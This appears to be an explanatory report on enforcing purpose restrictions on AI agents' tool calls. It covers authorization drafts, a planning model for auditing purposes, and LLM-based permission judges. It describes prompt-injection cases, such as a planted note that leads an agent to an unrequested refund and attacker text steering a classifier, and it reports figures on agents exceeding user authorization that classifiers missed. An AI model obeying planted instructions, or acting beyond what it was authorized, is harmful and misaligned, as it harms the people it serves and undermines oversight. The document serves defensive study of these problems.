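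*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. An agent's software submits a description of its task, and a person approves a specific set of permissions derived from it. The description can include a purpose, but the system must not use this to grant, widen or restrict any permission, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a more convincing purpose.

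In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), the agent proposes what it intends to do in natural language. A server acting for the user then shows the proposal, the agent's history and its justification to the person or AI that has to decide. Hardt intends this for decisions that nobody can reduce to rules in advance.

| Draft | Who supplies the purpose | Effect on decisions | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
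| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | requesting service, subject to the token service | services may test it | 31 January 2027 |
| Barney and colleagues | fixed at the start of the task | software matches it with policy tags | 28 August 2026 |
| McGuinness | agent's software | none | 7 January 2027 |
| Hardt | agent | a person or an AI considers it | 7 February 2027 |

Only the first of these is a working group document. The others come from individuals, and the version by Barney and colleagues has expired. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), which would have conveyed the original intent behind an agent's permitted actions, and IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, which added the context of the task to tokens, have also expired. New proposals keep appearing. *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026), a September draft that expires on 8 March 2027, includes a validation step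 before each action. A company adopting a standard purpose field for agents would have to choose among unfinished documents that give the field different functions.

### What a signature proves

Suppose the retailer's login system signs a statement that an employee started the 14:10 run for a delivery enquiry. Any service that receives the statement can verify that the login system issued it and that nobody has altered it since. This helps protect against prompt injection. The login system set the purpose before the agent opened the delivery notes, so the customer's planted text can't change it to "compensation".

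The signature doesn't show that the employee chose the right button or that any particular tool call serves a delivery enquiry. The request for the $180 refund would still have a valid signature, and only a rule about which purposes allow refunds would stop it.

If the model writes the purpose and a token service signs it, the signature shows only that the service accepted the text, which may have come from the planted note. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the token service to ensure that a token's scope doesn't exceed that of the original credential, but the agent's original credential may well cover refunds.

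The tag matching in the draft by Barney and colleagues has a similar limit. They say the software must verify that a requested action falls within the stated purpose. In their example, an agent auditing fourth-quarter revenue may read financial and customer records. Those permissions would also let it look up one customer's phone number, and a tag for customer records can't show whether the audit needs that number. McGuinness says his draft deliberately leaves out the question of whether an action serves its purpose.

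Even if the stated purpose were correct and came from a trusted source, checking it would block only calls that serve a different purpose. The check would allow a refund on the wrong order, because the refund is still for compensation. It would also allow an agent to read five years of orders to explain one late parcel, because the agent is still working on a delivery enquiry.

### Audit and accountability

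Stated purposes are still worth collecting, because investigators can compare them with what happened. The refund in the late-parcel run was within every limit, but a recorded purpose would show in the log that it was made during a delivery enquiry. The retailer could then search for every other run with a refund during a delivery enquiry. The search could also find cases where staff reasonably expected a refund, which would help the retailer correct its labels before it starts refusing anything.

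A stated purpose can also make somebody responsible. An employee who writes "FOR Service-Updates" and uses the addresses for a private business has left a false statement in the record, and the retailer can discipline them for it. An agent's own statement doesn't create that responsibility, so the retailer needs to record who started the run and what purpose that person chose. It can log the model's stated reason separately, as evidence of what the model wrote.

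A required purpose field might also reduce ordinary overreach. If an agent accurately labelled an unnecessary lookup "background research", a policy could refuse it. The field would not help stop unnecessary calls that the agent labelled as part of the task.

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft on agent identity, requires logs that reveal tampering and recommends that operators be able to reconstruct an agent's whole chain of actions. It leaves it to other documents to specify how a task is translated into permissions. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) would add records of what the user confirmed and how one agent delegated work to another.

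Somebody who finds a complete transaction token in a log could reuse it until it expires, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid logging the whole token. A service may log the contents without the signature, or a hash that an auditor can match with the token service's own records. If the retailer keeps only the contents, it loses the proof that nobody changed the purpose.

Barney and colleagues go further to protect privacy. They say the system must not keep the full contents of the purpose field after the session, and they recommend keeping only a risk score and the response it triggered. The system would use the purpose to decide on each call and then normally discard it, so a later auditor could see how risky the refund had seemed but not what the run was for.

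## Judging purpose by whether an action belongs to a plan

A signed purpose of "delivery enquiry" doesn't establish whether opening the warehouse log serves a delivery enquiry. Byun and Li's labels don't either, because somebody has to decide in advance which purposes go with which data. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) found that every earlier method they reviewed assumed actions already had purpose labels and offered only intuition for choosing them. Their proposed definition is that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

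### The physician and the X-ray

The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which tests for bone damage with a new method of analysing X-rays. The physician X-rays a patient and sends the medical record to the practice. US health privacy law allows such disclosures only for certain purposes, including treatment. The physician says the referral was for a diagnosis, but a hospital auditor notices that the physician also profits from it.

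Whether the referral was for treatment depends on the situation at the time, including the patient's condition, and on the order of events. If the physician had sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice would have had nothing to analyse, so the referral could not have been for treatment.

Now suppose the X-ray shows the problem clearly. The physician can make the diagnosis without the practice, so the referral is redundant. If you remove it and keep the other steps, the patient still gets a diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues borrowed this test from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation.

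An action can be for a purpose even if the purpose could be achieved without it. Suppose the physician needs outside help with a diagnosis and could ask either of two specialists. Neither referral is necessary, but whichever one the physician makes is for the diagnosis. That referral would fail a stricter test that required the action to be necessary, but it passes the redundancy test because removing it from what the physician actually did would leave the patient without a diagnosis.

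Purposes can also be a matter of degree. A referral can be for treatment even when the X-ray is clear, if a second opinion makes the diagnosis more reliable. It can also be for treatment even if the practice's test finds nothing, since the physician was still trying to reach a diagnosis.

### The planning model

To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when outcomes are uncertain:

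*m = (S, A, t, r, γ)*.

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. The function *t(s, a)* gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*, and the reward *r(s, a)* measures how well that action serves the purpose. (Here *s* and *r* no longer stand for subject and resource.) The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A plan assigns one action to every state. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and then acting as well as possible, is

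*Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ t(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)*,

where *V(s)* is the highest value of *Q* that any action achieves in that state. An optimal plan always picks an action whose value equals *V(s)*.

Discounting rules out most pointless actions because they delay a reward, but it doesn't rule out those taken after the last reward, when there is nothing left to delay. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns zero reward, and reject any optimal plan that keeps acting when stopping would earn as much.

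The numbers in this late-parcel example are invented. The purpose is for the customer to know why the parcel is late. Sending an explanation earns a reward of 10, every other action earns nothing, and *γ* is 0.9. The courier's record gives the reason 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the agent can use a shipment number from that record to search the warehouse log, which gives the reason half the time. If the log doesn't give the reason, the agent can do nothing more.

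Once the agent knows the reason, the best value is 10. If the courier's record gave no reason, the best value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. At the start of the run, the best value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4.5) = 8.01.

| State | Action | Value of action | Best value | Fits an optimal plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's record gave no reason | Search warehouse log | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Agent knows the reason | Search warehouse log | 9 | 10 | No |
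| Agent knows the reason | Refund $180 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Agent knows the reason | Send explanation | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Agent has sent the explanation | Refund $180 | 0 | 0 | No, redundant |

Once the agent has found the reason, the refund is worth 9 because it delays the explanation by one step. The two rows for the log search could describe the same tool call with the same attributes. The search serves the purpose when the courier's record is unhelpful, even if the log turns out to be unhelpful too.

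Judging each action in the state where it occurs also corrects a flaw in the simple removal test. If an agent reads the same reason in two places, removing either reading leaves the other, so both look redundant. Under the model, only the later reading is redundant, because the agent already knows the reason by then.

### Auditing a log

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, the conference version of 2012, Tschantz, Datta and Wing turn the definition into an audit program. It takes a model of the environment and a log of states and actions. After confirming that the log is possible under the model, it applies two checks to each action. The action fails if it is worse than the best one available,

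*Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) < V(sᵢ)*,

or if it is worth no more than stopping,

*Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ 0 and aᵢ ≠ Stop*.

On the late-parcel run, the agent made the refund before writing to the customer. The refund fails the comparison with the best action because its value is 9 and the best action's value is 10. If the agent had made the refund after sending the message, both values would be zero and the refund would pass that comparison, but it would still fail because it would be worth no more than stopping.

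*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proves that a possible log fits some optimal plan without redundant actions exactly when every action passes both checks. The auditor therefore never has to list the plans, of which there are 5⁶⁴ in a model with 64 states and five actions.

The test of whether a log is possible could report false violations for agents. A plan has one action for each state, so the program reports a violation if the log shows two different actions in the same state. Suppose the order database times out and the agent tries another tool. Unless the model includes "database timed out" as a separate state, the audit will flag the agent even though it was only working around a fault.

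### What a log can't prove

Let *L* be the set of all sequences of states and actions that could have produced the log. If the log is complete, *L* contains only one. Let *B(p)* be the set of sequences that could result from planning optimally for purpose *p*, without redundant actions. If

*L ∩ B(p) = ∅*,

the person was not planning only for *p*, at least under the model's assumptions. But if the log does fit *p*, it may also fit another purpose.

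In the example of Tschantz and colleagues, the practice's test has an 80% chance of producing a diagnosis when the X-ray is unclear, so referring the patient is the best action for treatment. Referral is also the best action for profit if the practice earns a fee each time. The two purposes lead to different actions only when the X-ray is clear, which happens 90% of the time in the example. A physician who refers everybody for the money will probably be caught, but a log that covers only a patient with an unclear X-ray can't reveal the motive.

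Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance from a log. They don't think this matters much, because a person whose log fits the allowed purpose is at worst doing the right thing for the wrong reason. That argument is fair for a single action. If a customer is owed $180 and the agent pays it only because of a planted note, the customer still gets the right amount. But the same agent might also obey a note planted by a customer who is owed nothing.

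When a rule instead forbids a purpose, such as "not for profit", a log that doesn't fit that purpose shows that the person followed the rule, while a log that fits it is inconclusive. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only logs that fit the forbidden purpose but no allowed one.

They also argue that blunter rules are justified because motives are hard to prove. They write that many hospitals would forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion first. An attribute policy can enforce such a ban by checking whether the referring physician owns the practice.

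### Why matching roles to purposes rarely works exactly

The model also shows what purpose labels like Byun and Li's can achieve. Matching roles to those labels in effect gives each user a fixed set of actions, *A′*. Tschantz and colleagues show that this enforces a purpose exactly only if

*B(p) = (S × A′)∗*.

The star means any number of repetitions in any order, so every possible sequence of the actions in *A′* would have to serve the purpose, whatever the state.

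The late parcel example doesn't meet this condition. If *A′* includes the log search, the agent can also search the log in the 80% of runs where it has already found the reason in the courier's record. If *A′* leaves it out, 10% of customers don't get an explanation that the agent could have found. Any set that lets the agent send one explanation also lets it send 50.

Agents' tasks seldom have the required form, because they usually have an end point and an agent's next step depends on what it has just found. Role matching can still make sense where refusing access would be dangerous. For example, some hospitals let physicians open any record so that nobody has to wait in an emergency, then audit the accesses afterwards.

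A planning model can also help the retailer find a better rule. Tschantz and colleagues used one for a regional exchange of medical records, where it was unclear when a physician could read a record "for treatment" before the patient had come in. In their model, the physician either reads one patient's record or studies medical literature, which helps with every patient. If a given patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being next, and the chance that anyone comes in is about 97%, reading the record is the better choice only if it would help that patient roughly 9,700 times as much as studying would (0.97 / 0.0001). An administrator could turn this into a simple rule that physicians may read a record in advance only if the patient is much more likely than average to need care.

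The retailer could do the same with the warehouse log. The calculation shows that the missing attribute is whether the courier's record gave a reason. If an interceptor supplied that value, an ordinary policy could refuse the search when the record gave a reason.

### What people mean by "for a purpose"

A survey in the 2012 papers tested the definition against ordinary usage. Participants read about a hospital that shares medical records with outside specialists only to treat the patient. In the story, a case worker shares a record as part of a plan. Each participant judged four versions of the story.

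| Only goal of the case worker's plan | Did the treatment succeed? | Participants who said the worker obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% |
| Reduce costs | Yes | 24% |
| Reduce costs | No | 17% |

The goal of the plan made a large difference, and the outcome made very little. This is good evidence against the view that an action is for a purpose only if it actually furthers that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues recruited participants online for $0.50 each and excluded 20 who got more than one factual question about the stories wrong, which left 187 people in the results.

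The evidence for their own definition is a little weaker. Every story described a plan, which may have prompted participants to judge by the plan. Some participants also accepted the cost-cutting worker's action because someone planning for treatment would have done the same. On that view, an action is for a purpose if a hypothetical planner pursuing that purpose would have chosen it. The audit also uses this test, because it has no access to the real plan. The survey couldn't test this view, since the stories didn't specify whether such a planner would have shared the record.

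### Checking before access

An audit flags the $180 refund after the customer already has the money. In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015) designed a check that runs before each access. They define a purpose by a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order, and treat the purpose as achieved when the workflow finishes successfully. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard had already proposed using workflows to enforce purpose in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*.

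Under the 2015 framework, each request must pass an ordinary permission check, and the system must also find at least one way for the workflow to finish. In the example, an employee of a company that helps students find jobs interviews a student, who decides whether to share academic transcripts. The company then looks at the student's records, searches for jobs and proposes some. To avoid bias, different employees must do the interview and the search, but the interviewer must also make the proposal. If the interviewer were the only person allowed to search for jobs, the system would refuse the interview because the workflow could never finish.

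Deciding whether a workflow can finish can take a lot of computation. Even with a single rule that two tasks need different people, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The system also has to repeat the check for each request, because a solution found before the interview may assume that the student won't share the transcripts, and no longer works if the student does.

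De Masellis and colleagues write the ordering rules in temporal logic. A rule for the late parcel might be

*¬message U courier*,

where *U* means "until". The agent can't write to the customer until it has read the courier's record, which it must do at some point. If the workflow for a delivery enquiry consists of reading the order, the courier's record and the warehouse log, and sending a message, it has no place for a refund. The system would refuse the $180 before anyone paid it.

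A workflow doesn't require the best possible plan, so it allows harmless detours, but it also allows needless log searches unless somebody adds a rule against them. The check shows only that the purpose can still be achieved, so an employee could start the job-hunting workflow, read a student's transcripts and then abandon the workflow. The larger problem for agents is that somebody has to write the workflow first, and companies often use agents for tasks whose steps nobody has worked out.

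### Where the definition runs into trouble

The planning approach needs a model of the environment, including everything the person or agent could have done instead. The retailer could use old tickets to estimate how often the courier's record gives a reason, but not to find the reward function. The refund failed the audit because the model gives it a reward of zero, since the employee wanted only an explanation. If the employee had written "sort out this complaint", somebody would have to decide how much reward a refund should get, and that decision would largely determine the audit's result.

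The model also grows quickly as each state includes more of the past actions. In the experiments with medical records, including the physician's last two actions produced 64 states, and one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds. Including three actions produced 625 states, and an audit took between 4 and 70 minutes. The program was unoptimised and ran on a small laptop, so a modern system would be much faster, but an agent with 40 tools and a long history would need a far larger model.

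Another weakness is that the audit requires optimal conduct. Suppose the employee did want the customer compensated, so a refund earns a reward of 5 and an explanation still earns 10. Once the agent knows the reason, explaining first and then refunding is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, while refunding first is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The audit would flag an agent that refunded first, even though the employee wanted both actions. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is too high for people, but they see one benefit in the false alarms, which can show where someone could plan better. When a rule forbids a purpose, such as profit, the same strictness causes the audit to miss violations, because someone who pursues profit clumsily doesn't follow the best plan for it.

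Cases with several purposes at once are harder still, but the definition works if a person considers the purposes one after another. In one example, Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games website for marketing reasons, then tells its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues think the notice keeps the promise, because Yahoo had already decided on the new name and sent the notice for customer service.

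It doesn't handle their example of a traveller from Philadelphia, who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. The traveller prefers driving to flying, but has time for both events only by flying to each. Suppose driving to an event is worth 9, flying 7 and missing it 0. Ignoring the discount, flying to both is worth 14 and driving to only one is worth 9, so the traveller flies.

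The conference pays only for travel that is solely for the lecture. Its auditor can object that the traveller would have driven to Washington if not for the meeting, so the flight wasn't only for the lecture. The employer is even less likely to pay for it, since nobody needs to fly to Washington to reach New York. Under a looser test, a flight is for an event if the traveller wouldn't have taken it without considering that event. Each flight would then be for both events, and the conference could end up paying for the flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues leave the case unresolved, but they suspect that the Washington flight was for the lecture, under the constraint that it mustn't make the traveller miss the meeting.

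Agents face this problem constantly, because employees usually want several things at once. The standard approach is to combine the purposes in a weighted sum, but this can justify almost any action. Suppose pleasing the customer gets even 1% of the weight, and a refund would please the customer. Issuing a refund after giving the explanation then scores slightly higher than stopping at the explanation, so the refund passes the audit. To prevent this, the model must also include the refund's cost to the retailer.

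In a later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extend the definition from actions to the use of information. In their models, the planner can't see the whole state, which is closer to the situation of an agent that hasn't yet opened the warehouse log.

### What an agent's written plan adds

The auditor in these papers sees what a person did and must infer which plans could have led to it. A language model can instead write down its plan before its first call. On the late-parcel run, the agent might plan to read the order and the courier's record, search the warehouse log if the record shows no reason for the delay, and then write to the customer.

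Such a plan can cover situations that never arose. The physician's log for one unclear X-ray fits both treatment and profit, but a written plan to refer every patient would fit only profit. If the retailer's software stores the plan before the agent opens the delivery notes, the plan is also as safe from a planted note as a purpose in the login token is, and the refund is easy to recognize as a departure from the plan.

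A departure from the plan may still be justified. For example, an agent that discovers a second parcel sent by mistake should probably do something it hadn't planned. Being in the plan also isn't enough to show that an action serves the purpose. If the agent had planned a goodwill refund from the start, the retailer would still have to determine whether a refund helps to explain a delay.

The written plan is also only text from the model, so it has the same weakness as the agent's stated reason. But the retailer can test the plan in a way that a hospital cannot test a physician. It can run the agent many times on copies of the same task, changing only whether the courier's record gives a reason, and count how often the agent searches the log. The results may not match a single plan, because a model can act differently in identical situations. Suppose the agent searched the log in nine of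 ten runs when the record gave no reason, and in three of ten when it gave one. The written plan would then describe most of the agent's behaviour, but not those three searches.

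## Using a language model to judge whether a call serves the request

Before each tool call, the retailer can show another language model the employee's message and the proposed call, and ask whether the call serves the request. Unlike repeated test runs, which can reveal an agent's habits, this check is practical before every call. It takes a few seconds and needs no purpose labels, workflow or reward function. On the late-parcel run, a capable model would probably detect that nobody had asked for a refund.

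In the simplest design, the model is a direct judge: it returns "allow" or "deny", and the enforcement point carries out the answer. Alternatively, the model can fill in attributes, such as whether the tool fits the request, and leave the decision to fixed rules. If *q* is everything the model reads about a call, the direct judge computes

*decision = J(q)*,

and the attribute design computes

*decision = f(M(q))*,

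where *M(q)* is the list of values the model fills in and *f* is an ordinary policy. Given the same input twice, *f* always returns the same decision, but *J* and *M* may not return the same output.

### Direct judges

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether direct judges follow an authorization that they can read. Each scenario keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence about permission. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once it has been revoked. A judge that rejects every refund gets half of these cases wrong.

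Of the eight judges tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard got all 160 cases right. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed every lawful request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

Some judges blocked calls because the software couldn't read their answers. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its findings and evidence along with its decision, and all 80 forbidden requests were stopped. The model denied only 22 of them, and the other 58 were stopped because its answer was unreadable. The same problem blocked lawful requests, and only 10 out of 80 went through. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 went through.

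These cases are easier to judge than the late-parcel run in one respect, because the text states who has delegated what. In that run, a model judging the $180 refund has only the employee's message and must infer the rest.

### MetaPermit's attributes and rules

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, chose the attribute design. For each tool call, a model fills in five "meta-attributes", which describe how the call relates to the user's request. (NIST's 2014 guide uses "metaattribute" for something else, namely information about an attribute itself.)

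| Meta-attribute | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| intent_is_action | Does the user want an action or just a conversation? | true, false |
| intent_clarity | Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| intent_risk | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| intent_tool_alignment | Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
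| intent_input_alignment | Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

A "prerequisite" tool is required for the task, while a "supporting" tool is useful but not essential. The policy engine then checks nine rules in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Rule | Applies when | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user wants no action | Deny |
| 2 | the goal is incomprehensible | Deny |
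| 3 | the tool is misaligned | Deny |
| 4 | the arguments are misaligned | Deny |
| 5 | the goal is ambiguous and the risk high | Deny |
| 6 | the tool is only supporting and the risk high | Deny |
| 7 | the risk is low | Allow |
| 8 | the goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite | Allow |
| 9 | no earlier rule applied | Deny |

These rules use the first-applicable algorithm, with a catch-all denial at the end. The five attributes have only 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations, and the rules allow eight of them, so a reviewer could check the whole policy in a few minutes. Every valid combination matches one of the first eight rules, so the catch-all, rule 9, applies only to malformed output.

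In the paper's main example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. The agent reads her transactions, one of which contains a note from an attacker called Eve. The note impersonates Alice and tells the agent to send $1,500 to Eve. If the agent obeys, the model that fills in the attributes sees a transfer to Eve and returns

*(true, clear, high, direct, misaligned)*.

Alice wants an action, her goal is clear, and a transfer is the right tool for a refund, so rules 1 to 3 don't apply. Rule 4 applies because nothing in Alice's request justifies the recipient. MetaPermit blocks the transfer and returns a message to the agent that the user didn't specify this recipient. When the agent retries with Bob's account, the last value changes to "aligned" and rule 8 allows the payment.

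Explaining a denial also helps agents finish their work. In 70 cases with denials, agents completed 60% of tasks when they received a full explanation, 53% when they received only "tool call denied" and 50% when they received no message.

On the late-parcel run, the model would probably mark the refund tool as misaligned, and rule 3 would block the $180 refund. But it might instead classify a goodwill refund as "supporting" an apology. Rule 6 would then block the refund if the model rated it high-risk, and rule 7 would allow it if the model rated it low-risk. Rule 7 would also allow most needless lookups, since a search of the warehouse log can be low-risk and "supporting" even when the agent already knows why the parcel is late.

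One model call fills in all five values, and it takes in the results of earlier tool calls as well as the user's request. Text in those results could therefore affect intent_is_action and intent_clarity, although Ma and colleagues say it can't because both are defined to depend only on the request. In a test with 95 malicious calls, the researchers planted text that revealed the rules and specified which values to return. It changed intent_is_action to the attacker's preferred value in 2.1% of calls and intent_clarity in 1.1%. Random variation might explain such small numbers, but the planted text could not have been the cause if separate calls, given only the user's request, had set these two values. The planted text lowered the risk rating in 16.8% of calls. MetaPermit still blocked all 95, because the model classified the arguments as not fitting the request.

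### Security gained and tasks lost

The main tests used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data agents read. Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases in seven task suites on two main models. The same model acted as the agent and filled in the attributes.

On Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.49% to 0%, and task completion fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. On MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and task completion fell from 62.77% to 53.92%. No malicious call went through on either model. The remaining 0.08% was six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, as it rejected the instruction.

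The average loss in completed tasks conceals large differences between suites. Shopping, daily life and GitHub come from AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended.

| Tasks completed under attack | Qwen3-235B alone | With MetaPermit | MiniMax-M2.7 alone | With MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 65.2% | 77.1% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Banking | 70.6% | 65.0% | 74.2% | 66.5% |
| Shopping | 45.1% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 16.7% |
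| Daily life | 61.0% | 14.8% | 54.8% | 35.6% |
| GitHub | 69.1% | 19.2% | 54.5% | 29.7% |

On the workspace tasks, Qwen3-235B completed more with MetaPermit than without it, probably because attacks no longer diverted it. On the open-ended tasks, the number it completed fell by more than two-thirds. Two other defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard, did even worse on these tasks, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed almost none of them with either defence.

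AgentDyn includes instructions from third parties that an agent may need to follow. Under MetaPermit's prompt, however, the model should mark arguments as misaligned if they come only from outside content and the original request doesn't need them. That rule stops the payment to Eve, but it could also stop an agent from using a new delivery address in a customer's note. Ma and colleagues also derived their attributes from AgentDojo's tasks, so the attributes probably fit those tasks better. A support agent that handles complaints probably faces tasks more like AgentDyn's.

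A weaker model protected less. With Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 9.01% to 1.50%, and task completion from 45.63% to 31.94%.

All of these cases involve an attacker, so the results give little evidence of how often MetaPermit would stop a refund that the agent came up with unprompted. Such a refund can look more like an attempt to help than a payment to a stranger does.

### Consistent decisions and traceable mistakes

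Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs to test how consistent decisions remain when a model supplies the attributes.

| Output on MiniMax-M2.7 | Never varied in 20 repeats |
|---|---|
| All five meta-attributes | 6% of queries |
| MetaPermit's verdict | 42% |
| Direct judge's verdict | 32% |

Fixed rules can't add variation, but they can remove it, because different lists of values often lead to the same decision. The values varied between attempts for 47 of the 50 queries. The verdict stayed the same for 18 of those, but for the other 29, MetaPermit allowed the call on some attempts and denied it on others. The paper describes MetaPermit as 31% more consistent than the direct judge, which amounts to five more queries with a consistent verdict.

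MetaPermit can give different verdicts on the same query, which is a problem when agents retry. On average, about 10% of its verdicts differed from the most common one for that query. If an unwanted refund had a 10% chance of approval each time, and the attempts were independent, an agent that tried five times would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting it approved. MetaPermit reuses its earlier values for identical queries, but the denial message becomes part of the history that the model reads, so a retry is usually a new query.

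Fixed rules make decisions easier to trace. If the $180 refund went through, the log might show that rule 7 allowed it because the model had marked it "supporting" and "low" risk. The retailer could then change the definition of low risk to exclude payments. When a model judges the call directly, its "allow" doesn't identify a specific rule or definition to change.

A traceable value can still be false, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their policy engine can't verify the values it receives. Someone can check "region = west" against the staff directory, but no database contains the correct value of intent_tool_alignment, which estimates whether an action serves the user's objective (what Siu and colleagues called *Hₐ*).

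The MetaPermit paper's comparison of completed tasks also doesn't show how much the attribute design itself contributes. On a sample of the attack cases, MetaPermit completed 45.66% of tasks on MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 41.96% for the direct judge, and 29.25% compared with 12.75% on Qwen3-235B. The paper says that only the output format differed. However, MetaPermit's prompt, as printed, also includes guidance on which sources to distrust and which instructions to ignore, guidance that the direct judge's much shorter prompt lacks.

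In another test, attacks succeeded in one of 105 cases with intent_input_alignment and in two without it, a difference too small to support any conclusion. The test with 95 malicious calls is better evidence for this attribute, because the attribute alone would have blocked all of them.

### Risk, uncertainty and necessity

A model doesn't have to choose between allowing and denying a call. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, proposed a judge that can refer a decision to a person. The judge writes a policy for a new task and reports two numbers. The risk *R* comes from scores that the company has assigned to each tool, for example by taking the highest. The uncertainty *v*, between 0 and 1, measures how unsure the judge is of its own policy. A person has to approve the task if

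*R > θ_R or v > θ_v*,

where the two thresholds are the company's choice.

Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments, but they describe scenarios with invented scores. In one, an agent asks to change the firewall to isolate a compromised database. The change has a risk of 9.5 out of 10, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their thresholds of 8 and 0.6, so the request goes to a security analyst. In another, an agent counts new sales leads and posts the total. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, so the judge approves the request without human review.

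One way they suggest to measure uncertainty is to run the judge several times and see how much its answers differ. MetaPermit's inconsistency would then be useful, because the retailer could send refunds with varying verdicts to an employee. Repeated runs would not catch a judge that gives the same wrong answer every time. The risk score belongs to the tool, so it is the same for wanted and unwanted refunds and doesn't help identify purpose.

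*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) puts the judge at a lower level. It intercepts a coding agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A model judges whether each access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The system denies any unsafe access, even if the task needs it, and allows any access that is safe and clearly necessary. The less obvious the need, the more certain the model has to be that the access is safe.

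The same access can therefore get different decisions on different tasks. An agent may change a user's shell settings if the task is to add a folder to the search path, but not if the task is to update a README file. AgentBouncer can also detect actions that a tool's name and arguments don't reveal. In one test, a tool described as a software patch checker secretly tried to delete a system password file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its work. If the retailer's refund tool ran on a machine with such a check, the judge could detect that the tool had started sending orders to an analytics company.

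In 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there was no attack, supervised agents completed 72.94% of tasks, about as many as unsupervised agents. The system wrongly denied some access during 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of them failed as a result, because many programs can work around a denial.

Asking a model about every system call would be impractical. A typical task produced about 28,000 calls, and Joos and Pradel estimate that judging them all would take more than 25 hours and cost about $13. Fixed rules and stored decisions handled all but about eight of these calls, which reduced the cost to less than half a cent.

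This design puts safety ahead of necessity, so it allows a clearly safe access even if nobody can say what it is for. Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that look harmless by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The design might also allow an agent to open five years of orders to explain one late parcel, because each read looks harmless.

### Permission classifiers in coding agents

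Companies already ship coding agents in which direct judges replace the people who would otherwise approve risky commands. Those people were not very attentive; Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, so planted text can't reach it directly, or the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. However, it also can't determine where a tool call's arguments came from. A similar classifier at the retailer could detect that nobody had asked for a refund, but if the agent refunded order 48231 instead of 48213, it might not be able to determine which order the customer meant.

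A fast filter examines each action, and a slower step with written reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. Together they blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

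*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests written to leave the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload.

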